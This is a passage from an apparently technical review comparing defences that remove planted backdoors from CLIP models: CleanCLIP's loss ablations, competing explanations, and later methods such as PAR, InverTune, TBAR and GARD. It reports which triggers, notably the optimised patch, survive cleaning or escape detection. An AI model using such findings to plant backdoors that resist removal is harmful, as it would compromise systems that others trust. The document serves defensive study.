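The ablation used only one learning rate. Verma and colleagues searched more widely and found that either loss alone can lower attack success if the updates are large enough to damage the model. The ablation also didn't separate the image half of the within-modality loss from the caption half. The backdoor is in the image encoder, so the image half probably accounts for most of the defense's effect. If so, a defender could skip EDA and its scrambled captions, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test this.

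### More weight on the within-modality loss

If the within-modality loss removes the backdoor, giving it more weight should make the attack succeed less often. Bansal and colleagues tested this on the Blended attack by setting that loss's weight, λ2, to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 while keeping the cross-modal loss's weight, λ1, at 1. Attack success fell with every increase, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

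CleanCLIP shows the effect of varying λ2 only as a graph, but the ablation gives the values at both ends. With λ2 at 0, attack success is 99.0%. With the within-modality loss alone, which is the limit as λ2 grows, attack success is 0.5% and accuracy drops to 11.09%. Raising λ2 from 0 to 1 lowers attack success by about 90 percentage points, so further increases can lower it by at most ten more.

For BadNet on the usual model, raising λ2 from 1 to 8 lowered attack success by less than three percentage points. On the model trained on only 500,000 pairs, the paper reports that the same change lowered it from 24.6% to 14%. The second comparison is doubtful because the paper's description of the experiment implies that the 24.6% already came from λ2 = 8.

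### The same ablation on OpenAI's models

Abdelraheem and colleagues repeated the most important part of the ablation on two much stronger models, OpenAI's vision transformers. They fine-tuned poisoned versions of both with CleanCLIP and, separately, with the cross-modal loss alone, keeping all other settings the same. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of CleanCLIP's reduction in attack success that the cross-modal loss achieved alone.

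| Model | Trigger | Attack success before | Cross-modal only | Both losses | Share due to cross-modal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 84.48% | 13.72% | 4.11% | 88% |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 99.67% | 2.01% | 0.05% | 98% |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 93.12% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 100% |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNet | 99.93% | 58.04% | 1.38% | 43% |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 99.94% | 14.28% | 0.27% | 86% |
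| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 99.80% | 37.74% | 0.07% | 62% |
| ViT-L/14 | Optimised patch | 99.97% | 93.31% | 73.63% | 25% |

For BadNet on Bansal and colleagues' CC3M model, the same calculation gives 0.2%. The within-modality loss therefore contributes anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on the model and the trigger. On the smaller transformer, ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs would have been nearly enough. On the larger one, adding the loss reduced the share of images on which the noise patch works from more than half to about 1 in 70.

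Adding the within-modality loss also changed clean accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points. For BadNet on the ViT-B/32, accuracy was 51.41% with or without it. The drop of roughly ten points that this model suffers under CleanCLIP must therefore come from fine-tuning on CC3M at this learning rate rather than from the added loss.

The cleaning data is one likely reason the cross-modal loss did so little for the CC3M models and so much here. The CC3M models had apparently gone through the same 100,000 pairs 64 times during pretraining, with the same loss, so more training on those pairs would have changed them little. OpenAI's models were pretrained on a different collection, and Abdelraheem and colleagues cleaned them with pairs that were not in the poisoning set either.

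The learning rates may matter too. Bansal and colleagues cleaned at a much lower rate than the one used to plant the backdoor, while Abdelraheem and colleagues cleaned at a higher one. This is a guess, because neither group varied these factors separately.

### Distances between images and their triggered copies

Attack success shows only which class the model picks. To see how cleaning changes the vectors themselves, Bansal and colleagues repeated their comparison of 500 photographs with triggered copies, which carried the Blended trigger, on the cleaned models. For vectors u and u′ of length 1, their measure is

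$$d = \lVert u - u' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, u')$$

so identical vectors have d = 0, and the cosine is 1 − d/2.

| Model | Average distance d | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned, then CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Poisoned, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Even in a healthy model, an image's vectors with and without the trigger are some distance apart, because the trigger adds noise to the whole picture. Poisoning increased this distance by 1.22, and CleanCLIP reversed 1.05 (86%) of the increase. After CleanCLIP, the trigger changes the image vector only slightly more than it would in a healthy model.

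The distance between triggered and clean images doesn't measure how well a method removes the backdoor, though. Supervised fine-tuning left a distance of 0.71, larger than CleanCLIP's, yet it cut Blended's attack success to zero, while CleanCLIP left it at 7 to 10%. A triggered photograph of a dog can be far from its clean copy without being near "banana", and then the attack fails. The average distance can also hide a minority of images that the trigger still moves to the target.

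One figure in the paper's appendix is hard to reconcile with its other results. In the poisoned model, clean banana photographs were 1.5 away from the triggered images. After CleanCLIP the distance was 0.5, less than the 0.57 between a triggered image and its own clean copy. If the backdoor were gone, a triggered photograph of a dog should be closer to its clean copy than to a photograph of a banana.

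The two averages may not be comparable, since the paper doesn't explain how it calculated the second one. Fine-tuning may also have drawn all the image vectors closer together, so that part of the drop from 1.62 to 0.57 would have nothing to do with the trigger. The distance between two unrelated clean photographs in the cleaned model would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give it.

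*Perturb and Recover* has similar evidence for other triggers in t-SNE plots, which draw vectors as points on a page so that near neighbours stay close together. After CleanCLIP, images with the noise patch are scattered among the clean ones, while images with structured triggers still form a separate group. This matches the attack success rates for those triggers but doesn't explain them.

### Three explanations

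The two papers offer three accounts of what CleanCLIP does to a backdoor:

- **Separate learning.** This is Bansal and colleagues' original argument, that training each encoder on its own kind of data weakens the link between the trigger and the target word.
- **Overlap.** According to *Perturb and Recover*, the encoder learns to ignore only triggers that resemble the alterations.
- **Movement.** *Perturb and Recover* also argues that fine-tuning removes a backdoor simply by taking the weights far enough from their poisoned values. The direction hardly matters, and neither does the loss.

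The accounts are not exclusive, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Effect of a higher λ2 | Effect of a higher learning rate | Cross-modal loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | Weakens any backdoor | Helps if it speeds up the within-modality learning | Leaves the backdoor |
| Overlap | Weakens only backdoors whose trigger resembles the alterations | Helps for the same triggers | Leaves the backdoor |
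| Movement | Little or none | Weakens any backdoor, at a cost in accuracy | Works if the updates are large enough |

None of the three accounts easily explains all the results so far. On the CC3M models, the cross-modal loss alone left the backdoor in place, as the first two accounts predict. On the ViT-B/32, it removed most of the backdoor without any altered copies, as the third predicts. On the ViT-L/14, fine-tuning with the cross-modal loss alone left 58.04% attack success, while adding the within-modality loss left 1.38% with the same learning rate and number of updates. The third account can explain that gap only if the added loss moved the weights much further.

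Verma and colleagues found that models pretrained with both the cross-modal and within-modality losses are harder to clean than models pretrained with the cross-modal loss alone. This is another problem for the separate-learning explanation. If training each encoder on its own data weakens the link between the trigger and the target, pretraining with both losses should produce a weaker backdoor that is easier to clean.

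### A λ2 of 1,000

*Perturb and Recover* tests the first account with the striped patch on OpenAI's ResNet-50, raising λ2 as high as 1,000. Attack success stayed roughly constant, and the highest λ2 values lowered clean accuracy.

At λ2 = 1,000 the cross-modal loss barely affects the updates, so this is close to fine-tuning on the within-modality loss alone. Doing that on the CC3M models had cut attack success below 1% for all four attacks, but here it damaged the model and left the backdoor working. This result is the clearest evidence against separate learning as a general explanation, because learning about images from images alone should weaken the trigger's link to "banana" whatever the trigger looks like.

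This doesn't contradict the original sweep, in which attack success fell steadily. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Bansal and colleagues | *Perturb and Recover* |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Noise over the whole image | Striped patch |
| Range of λ2 | 0.5 to 8 | Up to 1,000 |
| Model | ResNet-50 trained on CC3M | OpenAI's ResNet-50 |
| Attacker's route | Poisoned pretraining data | Poisoned fine-tuning data |
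| Share of poisoned pairs | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Effect on attack success | Falls steadily | Almost none |

The simplest way to reconcile the two sweeps is that the within-modality loss works against noise triggers but not striped ones. The table is also consistent with the loss working on weak models and failing on strong ones, or failing when the poison is ten times as concentrated. The ViT-L/14 results are evidence against the model-strength explanation, because the added loss clearly helped with a strong model, but those experiments used different triggers again. Nobody has run the two sweeps on one model with only the trigger changed.

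Neither sweep measured how far the weights moved. AdamW keeps the size of each step roughly constant when λ2 changes, but the total distance also depends on whether successive steps point in the same direction. A loss the model has not been trained on before tends to push the weights the same way for many updates in a row, whereas a loss it has already minimised gives small gradients that point in different directions and cancel out.

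In the original experiments, adding the within-modality loss may have changed both what the model learned and how far its weights moved. The movement account could then explain even the CC3M ablation. Verma and colleagues' test with deep clustering is some evidence against this idea, since adding a new loss didn't help with a model already trained with the other two.

### Higher learning rates

The argument that weight movement matters rests on five cleaning runs in *Perturb and Recover*, all with λ2 = 1 and on the same model with the striped patch. Before cleaning, this model had 57.6% clean accuracy and 99.8% attack success. The second row shows the settings the researchers chose for their other tests. The third column, calculated from the settings, is the peak learning rate times the number of updates, relative to the first run. It is a crude guide to how far the weights could have moved.

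| Peak learning rate | Passes and batch size | Rate × updates | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 passes, 256 | 1 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.00002 | 5 passes, 256 | 2 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.00003 | 5 passes, 256 | 3 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| 0.00002 | 5 passes, 512 | 1 | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| 0.00002 | 10 passes, 256 | 4 | 49.7% | 33.0% |

Tripling the learning rate cut attack success from 89.1% to 16.8%, which no value of λ2 had achieved. Accuracy also fell, from 55.5% to 49.8%. The researchers infer that CleanCLIP can remove a backdoor only by destroying the original model, and that its loss function contributes nothing.

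The runs fit the movement account fairly well. Two runs with the same product of learning rate and number of updates ended close together, although one had twice the learning rate and half the updates. The run in the last row fits less well. It had the largest product and lost as much accuracy as the run at 0.00003, but it left twice the attack success. That 16-point difference is probably too large to be chance, given how much runs of PAR on the same patch vary. Larger steps may disturb a backdoor more than a longer series of smaller ones, but two runs are weak evidence for that.

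The data don't establish that the within-modality loss contributes nothing, because every run in the table used both losses and a higher learning rate increases the effect of each. Showing that would require a run at a learning rate of 0.00003 with the cross-modal loss alone, which *Perturb and Recover* doesn't include. In the closest comparison, by Abdelraheem and colleagues, the added loss clearly contributed on the ViT-L/14, though only with other triggers.

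The single-loss ResNet-50 models trained from scratch lost little or no accuracy when cleaned, so "destroying" is also wrong as a general description. It is fair, if harsh, for the striped patch on OpenAI's model, where getting attack success below 20% meant losing almost eight points of accuracy.

The first increase in learning rate lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and attack success by 27 points. The second lowered them by 3.2 and 46 points. A defender who looked only at accuracy would not have found the right learning rate.

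### Whether the alterations contain noise

AutoAugment has no noise operation, so *Perturb and Recover*'s version of the overlap account can't be right. Of the 16 operations on AutoAugment's published list, five slant, shift or rotate the image, and nine change its colours, contrast or sharpness. Of the other two, one blanks out a square and the other mixes in a second photograph.

A weaker version of the account could still be true. Sharpening an image or stretching its range of brightness exaggerates the fine grain that most photographs contain, and an encoder trained to be less sensitive to exaggerated grain might also become less sensitive to noise. Slanting and rotating an image loosely resemble WaNet's warp. Mixing in a photograph resembles the Blended attack, except that the attack mixes in noise. These are only analogies, and no one has tested them by removing single operations from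 the list and repeating the cleaning.

*Perturb and Recover* gives as a second reason that structured triggers are still visible after the alterations. That is true of triggered images, but CleanCLIP's cleaning data contains none, so whether stripes would survive a change of colour has no direct effect on the fine-tuning.

In the smaller transformer, the cross-modal loss reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 99.67% to 2.01% without any altered copies. This result shows that noise backdoors can be removed without any overlap, and that at least some of them are fragile.

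The best evidence for overlap is still the experiment that included stripes among the alterations. It supports a narrower claim than either paper makes, namely that the within-modality loss can remove a backdoor when the altered copies contain its pattern. That claim also fits the sweep of the loss's weight up to 1,000, because putting more weight on a comparison that never involves stripes does not train the encoder to ignore them.

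### Where the backdoor sits in the weights

All three accounts treat fine-tuning as an external disturbance to the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues instead looked for the change in the weights that produces the backdoor.

The analysis used task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. The hypothesis was that a backdoored model's total weight change splits into a clean vector τ_c, which affects only ordinary images, and a trigger vector τ_t, which affects only triggered ones. This property is called disentanglement.

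They estimated the trigger vector as in their cleaning method, this time from 2,000 triggered images. They scaled this vector until subtracting it brought attack success to zero, and defined the clean vector as whatever remained of the total change. Then they measured how much the two interfere:

$$\begin{aligned}\xi(\alpha_c,\alpha_t) ={}& \Pr_{x\ \text{clean}}\left[f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c)\neq f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)\right]\\ &+\Pr_{x\ \text{triggered}}\left[f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t)\neq f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)\right]\end{aligned}$$

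Here θ₀ is the original model's weights, f(x; θ) is the class that a model with weights θ predicts for image x, and α_c and α_t scale the clean and trigger vectors. The first term is the share of clean images whose predicted class changes when the trigger vector is added to the clean vector. The second is the share of triggered images whose predicted class changes when the clean vector is added to the trigger vector. If the two vectors were perfectly separate, both terms would be zero.

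The error was low over a wide range of amounts for all three noise and warp triggers on a ViT-B/32. This is partly by design, since the method chooses the trigger vector so that subtracting it removes the backdoor. The design doesn't guarantee that clean images keep their classes, but most did. Across three image datasets, subtracting the vector reduced attack success to at most 2% on average and lowered clean accuracy by one to four percentage points.

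The vector also worked on other models. The researchers extracted one from a model trained on ImageNet with the target "orange" and subtracted it from a model trained on SUN397, where the same kind of patch had the target "river". Attack success fell from 91.20% to 0.99%, and accuracy fell from 74.76% to 69.29%. The vector must therefore mainly capture the response to the patch, and little about the target. For Blended, the same transfer reduced accuracy more, from 74.81% to 62.91%.

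Under the movement account, these results suggest that how far the weights must move to remove the backdoor depends on the direction. If one direction in the weights carries the backdoor, a short step back along it is enough. Clean pairs contain no information about that direction, so fine-tuning on them moves the weights mostly in other directions and affects the backdoor only incidentally. It therefore has to move the weights much further, which lowers accuracy. That would explain why attack success and accuracy fell together in the learning-rate sweep.

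Separation could also explain why the larger transformer needed the within-modality loss. Abdelraheem and colleagues cite earlier work in which tasks were more separate in larger models. The more separate the backdoor is from ordinary knowledge, the less an update on ordinary images will change it. Consistent with this, the cross-modal loss alone left far more of the backdoor in the ViT-L/14 than in the ViT-B/32. But separation doesn't explain why comparing images with altered copies affected the part of the backdoor that the cross-modal loss left in place.

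One could subtract the poisoned weights from the cleaned ones and calculate how much of the difference lies along the trigger vector, with and without the within-modality loss. This would take fairly little compute and could help explain why the recipe works. Abdelraheem and colleagues had the models needed for this but report no such figure. They also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, and a backdoor that forms during pretraining may be less separate from everything else the model learns.

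## Comparisons with later cleaning methods

Researchers who propose a new way to clean CLIP usually use CleanCLIP as a baseline, and at least six methods from 2024 to 2026 have been compared with it this way. Some of these methods keep CleanCLIP's losses and change the captions or the cleaning data, while others replace the within-modality loss or start by looking for the backdoor. Researchers proposing a rival method ran every comparison below, so they had more reason to tune their own method than CleanCLIP.

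The hardest test in most of these papers is the optimised patch from Liang's *BadCLIP*, which CleanCLIP often fails to remove.

### More versions of each caption

CleanerCLIP, first released as TA-Cleaner, keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that EDA changes a caption's meaning too little to break the link between an optimised trigger and its target.

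In each pass over the data, their program picks at most a few thousand captions and writes two short versions of each. The matching version keeps the main nouns and the verb. The mismatching version replaces the nouns, the verb or the adjectives with random words from lists of 3,000 terms. For "a brown dog chasing a ball", the two versions might be "dog chasing ball" and "teapot chasing violin". The third loss is much like the cross-modal loss in form. It pulls an image towards its own matching version and pushes it away from the mismatching versions and from other images' matching ones.

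The defender needs a program that parses sentences and the word lists, but no knowledge of the trigger. These are the results on OpenAI's ResNet-50 (attack success in %):

| Trigger | Before | Cross-modal loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 91.28 | 62.14 | 1.88 | 0.45 |
| Blended noise | 68.7 | 40.45 | 13.29 | 12.84 |
| Sine wave | 80.08 | 7.71 | 10.06 | 1.41 |
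| WaNet | 91.83 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Different for each image | 50.08 | 3.82 | 3.87 | 1.06 |
| Optimised patch | 99.27 | 96.22 | 69.87 | 17.85 |

The third loss gave a large gain against the optimised patch but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. It made almost no difference against blended noise.

Xun and colleagues used 1,000 captions per pass against the first five triggers and 3,000 against the optimised patch, because they knew the patch was a stronger attack. A defender wouldn't know that, but could always use 3,000, since accuracy stayed between 51.29% and 51.57% as the number of captions rose from 50 to 3,000.

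It is less clear why new captions should repair an image encoder. The third loss updates both encoders, but it might work partly by moving the vector for "banana" away from those of images with the trigger. A linear classifier on the cleaned image encoder would help settle this, as it did for Bansal and colleagues. Xun and colleagues trained such classifiers but report only their accuracy on images without the trigger.

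### Moving away from the poisoned model

PAR, the method that *Perturb and Recover* proposes, drops the within-modality loss. Its starting point is the movement account of how fine-tuning removes a backdoor. PAR keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and measures how far the vectors of clean images have moved from the copy's vectors:

$$S_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_j - u_j^{0}\rVert^2$$

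Here u_j⁰ is the frozen copy's vector for image j, and S_txt is the same average for captions. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{img}}\le\kappa]\,S_{\text{img}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{txt}}\le\kappa]\,S_{\text{txt}}\Big)$$

where κ is a threshold and 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. While a distance is below the threshold, increasing it lowers the loss, so fine-tuning pushes that encoder away from its poisoned outputs. Above the threshold the term disappears, and the cross-modal loss restores the match between images and captions. If a later batch falls below the threshold, the push starts again.

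The researchers set κ to 2.15. For vectors of length 1, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so an image's new vector is slightly more than 90 degrees from its old one.

A large distance doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If both encoders reversed the sign of every vector, the distance would reach its maximum of 4, but every similarity between an image and a caption would stay the same, and the trigger would still work. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't produce this reversal, but PAR's success is an experimental result and doesn't follow from its loss.

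On the ResNet-50, the striped-patch attack still succeeded 42.4% of the time after PAR and 62.3% after CleanCLIP. The rates were 0.1% and 61.8% for blended stripes, and 30.4% and 40.1% for the optimised patch. These comparisons are fairer than most because the researchers chose κ so that both methods had the same clean accuracy, 53.0%, in the striped-patch test.

PAR removes the striped-patch backdoor completely at higher thresholds, with some further loss of accuracy. But the CleanCLIP curve plotted for comparison varies only λ2, which hardly affects this backdoor. The learning rate does affect it, so a curve varying the learning rate would have been a harder test for PAR.

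PAR needs no knowledge of the trigger, and the PAR paper presents the method as unbiased towards any particular kind. However, PAR's fine-tuning adds random noise to the images and blanks out small squares. The paper suggests that CleanCLIP removes noise triggers because its alterations contain noise, and the same objection applies to PAR's own results on noise triggers. The added noise doesn't explain the result on blended stripes.

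After cleaning with PAR, the backdoor can also still affect answers ranked below the first. On the ViT-B/32 with blended triangles as the trigger, PAR reduced the attack's success rate on ImageNet to 15.9%. In the MSCOCO search test, however, the target was still among the top five captions for 91.5% of triggered images, compared with 98.5% after CleanCLIP.

A defender without trusted data could generate some. The researchers cleaned ViT-B/32 models with SynthCLIP, a collection of captions and images made with a text-to-image model. These are the results for the striped patch:

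| Cleaning pairs | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real (CC3M) | 54.4% | 50.1% |
| 250,000 synthetic | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| 500,000 synthetic | 48.0% | 3.7% |

The synthetic pairs removed more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by another four to six points, so they may just have changed the model more. The researchers didn't run CleanCLIP on the same pairs, which might have improved its results too.

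### Choosing cleaning data for the affected labels

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) leaves CleanCLIP's fine-tuning unchanged but chooses its data more carefully. Its method, EftCLIP, compares the poisoned CLIP's labels with the output of a segmentation model, which divides a picture into objects. If CLIP labels a photograph "umbrella" but the segmentation model finds no umbrella, EftCLIP checks CLIP's labels for separate regions of the picture. Labels that the rest of the picture doesn't support suggest a trigger.

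The method then counts how often each label is affected and builds a cleaning set with more pairs for the labels affected most often. The extra pairs could help in the same way as real banana photographs in ordinary cleaning data. The aim is to clean the model with fewer pairs, although the paper's set-up lists cleaning sets of the same sizes as Bansal and colleagues used.

In tests with 500 or 1,000 triggered images, Hossain and colleagues detected the trigger in 87 to 90% of cases. The search only works on images that contain the trigger, so the defender must already have some, for example in a batch of suspicious uploads, whereas CleanCLIP needs none. The search should also work best for patches, since a warp or faint noise covers the whole picture and leaves no distinct region to find.

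### Reconstructing the trigger

Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, try to recover the trigger from the model itself. They presented the method at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. It has three steps:

1. Find the target label. The program searches for one faint pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. In a poisoned model, the easiest mistake is usually the attacker's target. For the optimised patch, the pattern raised the number of ImageNet images classified as "mushroom" from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.
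2. Reconstruct a trigger. The program looks for a small patch or overlay that moves images towards the caption for that label and changes their appearance as little as possible.
3. Retrain the affected neurons. The program compares the model's internal activations with and without the reconstructed trigger, then fine-tunes only the neurons that respond most. The loss makes them respond alike in both cases and keeps the similarities between clean images and captions close to their old values.

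The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the original. For the noise patch, it worked on 83.73% of images, compared with 87.73% for the real trigger, and that was enough for the third step.

Sun and colleagues also tested CleanerCLIP and PAR. The table gives attack success rates (%) on OpenAI's ResNet-50, with "mushroom" as the target. The BadEncoder attack trains a white patch directly into the image encoder, without captions.

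| Trigger | Before | Cross-modal loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 87.73 | 33.67 | 4.62 | 3.87 | 6.03 | 0.02 |
| Blended noise | 96.35 | 64.10 | 52.36 | 11.38 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Sine wave | 82.57 | 55.59 | 36.72 | 9.89 | 22.94 | 0.28 |
| WaNet | 96.18 | 58.38 | 24.98 | 10.94 | 4.51 | 0.09 |
| BadEncoder | 80.13 | 19.71 | 5.21 | 0.19 | 2.27 | 1.02 |
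| Optimised patch | 98.36 | 86.03 | 75.17 | 21.16 | 17.78 | 0.49 |

InverTune also kept slightly more accuracy than CleanCLIP on the optimised patch, 55.25% against 54.18%. This may be partly because InverTune used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, and the test uses ImageNet's validation set, while CleanCLIP used 500,000 pairs from CC3M. The data alone doesn't explain the backdoor's removal, because when the researchers skipped the second step and fine-tuned with the faint pattern from the first, the attack still succeeded 54.33% of the time.

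InverTune also does less damage to an unpoisoned model. On OpenAI's ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points, whereas CleanCLIP lowered it by about four in Liang's test.

Unlike CleanCLIP, InverTune needs a list of candidate labels that includes the attacker's target or something very close to it. Sun and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which might not include a target such as a person's name or a brand. When the target was "mushroom" and they gave the later steps the label "agaric", a kind of mushroom, attack success still fell to 0.97%, but with "bee" it stayed at 78.88%. With WaNet, the first step narrowly chose "mushroom", which gained 26.38 percentage points, over "agaric", which gained 25.99, although choosing "agaric" would have done little harm.

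Sun and colleagues' measurements for InverTune also cast doubt on Xun and colleagues' explanation of why CleanCLIP fails on the optimised patch. Xun and colleagues argue that this trigger moves images among the real images of the target, leaving no separate group for CleanCLIP to break up. Sun and colleagues found that images with the trigger do form a separate group, and that at most 0.1% of them were nearest to the target class. Even if Xun and colleagues' explanation is wrong, CleanerCLIP may still work for another reason.

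### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

TBAR, a method by Abdelraheem and colleagues, subtracts the trigger vector from the poisoned weights, using a small validation set to choose how much to subtract. When the defender doesn't have the trigger, TBAR uses DECREE, an earlier detection method, to search for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same embedding. TBAR then treats the class that the model assigns to images with this pattern as the suspected target.

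Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in %:

| Model | Trigger | CleanCLIP | TBAR, trigger known | TBAR, trigger reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNet | 51.41 / 4.11 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 51.02 / 0.05 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 51.09 / 0.04 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNet | 68.99 / 1.38 | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
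| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 69.29 / 0.27 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 70.63 / 0.07 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 74.42 / 0.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | Optimised patch | 70.56 / 73.63 | 72.67 / 0.14 | – |

CleanCLIP removed nearly all of the backdoor on the standard triggers, so TBAR's advantage there is in accuracy. When the trigger was known, TBAR kept eight or nine more points of accuracy than CleanCLIP on the smaller model and three to five more on the larger one. On the optimised patch, TBAR also removed the backdoor, which CleanCLIP left mostly intact.

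The middle TBAR column isn't a like-for-like comparison, because knowing the trigger is a large advantage. A much cruder method also used the trigger, and only changed the larger model's weights to raise its loss on triggered pairs. It still cut attack success to 0.02% or less for all four triggers.

The last column gives the fair comparison, and in it TBAR still kept more accuracy than CleanCLIP in all six tests. However, TBAR left 15.28% attack success for the noise patch on the larger model, compared with 1.38% for CleanCLIP. It also has no result for the optimised patch, which DECREE fails to detect. TBAR worked much better with imperfect reconstructions than the cruder method, which left 99.93% attack success for blended noise on the larger model.

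### Altered images found by search

Both InverTune and TBAR can fail if the reconstruction is wrong. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, report that InverTune picks the wrong target for BadVision, an attack that adds a faint optimised pattern to the whole image. Their method doesn't estimate a target or a trigger.

GARD makes two altered copies of each clean image. One has a faint change to every pixel and the other has a square patch. A search adjusts both alterations to move the image's vector as far as possible from its original position. Fine-tuning then moves the vectors of the altered copies back:

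$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}} = \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} + \frac{\lambda_g}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(1-\langle g_j,u_j\rangle\big) + \frac{\lambda_p}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(1-\langle p_j,u_j\rangle\big)$$

Here g_j is the vector of the copy with the whole-image change, p_j is the vector of the copy with the patch, and the λs are weights. Training treats the clean image's vector u_j as fixed in the last two terms, so these terms move only the altered copies' vectors.

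The search doesn't use the target class but tends to find it. On a model with the optimised patch, Wang and colleagues searched for a 32-by-32 patch in the centre of the image, although the real trigger was 16 by 16 and in a corner. The patch they found raised the target's probability more than that of any other ImageNet class, but only by 3.43 percentage points on average, so it is far from a working copy of the trigger. A search over the whole image raised the target's probability by just 0.11 points. For BadVision, the whole-image search raised it by 30.61 points and the patch search by 0.03.

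Wang and colleagues report that with GARD, attack success was below 1% for all six attacks they tested, on both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32. Every other method in their comparison, including CleanCLIP, failed on at least one attack. GARD used 20,000 ImageNet photographs and CleanCLIP used 500,000 CC3M pairs, so GARD's data was again more similar to the data in the accuracy test.

GARD resembles the image part of CleanCLIP's within-modality loss. Both compare a clean image with an altered copy, but GARD searches for alterations that disturb the particular model being cleaned, while CleanCLIP uses AutoAugment, which picks them at random from a fixed list. GARD's results therefore fit the narrower overlap claim, that a within-modality loss can remove a backdoor when the altered copies provoke a response similar to the backdoor's. They don't isolate the effect of choosing different alterations,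 because GARD also drops the caption part of the loss and no longer pushes different images apart.

Compared with CleanCLIP, GARD needs little extra besides computation for its searches and a choice of patch size and pixel limit. But the six attacks used to test it don't include WaNet, whose warp is neither a patch nor a faint change to pixel values. Neither InverTune's tests nor GARD's include the striped patch, the triangles or the text trigger, so it is unknown whether either method works against them.

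### Ordinary fine-tuning in the same tables

Xun et al. and Sun et al. also fine-tuned with the cross-modal loss alone, at the same learning rate as CleanCLIP, so their results help show how much of the cleaning comes from the added loss. The next table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of CleanCLIP's reduction in attack success that the cross-modal loss achieved by itself.

| Trigger | Xun and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
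|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 33% | 65% |
| Blended noise | 51% | 73% |
| Sine wave | 103% | 59% |
| WaNet | 100% | 53% |
| Different for each image | 100% | – |
| BadEncoder | – | 81% |
| Optimised patch | 10% | 53% |

On OpenAI's ResNet-50, ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs usually accounted for at least half of the reduction in attack success. In Xun and colleagues' experiments, the within-modality loss added nothing useful against three of the six triggers. It helped most clearly against the noise patch, where it lowered attack success from 62.14% to 1.88% in one study and from 33.67% to 4.62% in the other.

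In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the added loss also lowered clean accuracy by two to three points for four of the six triggers. Abdelraheem and colleagues had found a difference of less than one point on OpenAI's vision transformers.

### Why CleanCLIP's results differ between papers

It is tempting to take the best result for each method and rank them all in one list. CleanCLIP's own results show why that doesn't work. The optimised patch had already produced figures from 40.1% to 89.6% on the ResNet-50, and the gap is even wider on the ViT-B/32:

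| | *Perturb and Recover* | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target label | Banana | Mushroom |
| Attack success before | 95.0% | 99.23% |
| Cleaning pairs | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Passes and batch size | 5 passes, 256 | 10 passes, 64 |
| Updates | about 4,900 | about 78,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0000045 |
| Clean accuracy after | 55.2% | 53.16% |
| Attack success after | 19.6% | 79.36% |

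InverTune's 0.17% on this encoder and the 19.6% were measured on two different backdoors. The target label is probably not the main reason for the gap. When Sun and colleagues tried four target labels on the ResNet-50, CleanCLIP's result stayed between 72.82% and 77.75%.

The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Sun and colleagues made about sixteen times as many updates at less than a quarter of the learning rate, yet their model lost more accuracy and more of the backdoor remained. In the learning-rate sweep on the striped patch, a longer run also removed less of the backdoor than a shorter run at a higher rate. Sun and colleagues used the same low rate for CleanCLIP as for ordinary fine-tuning, while the PAR researchers tried five combinations of settings for CleanCLIP.

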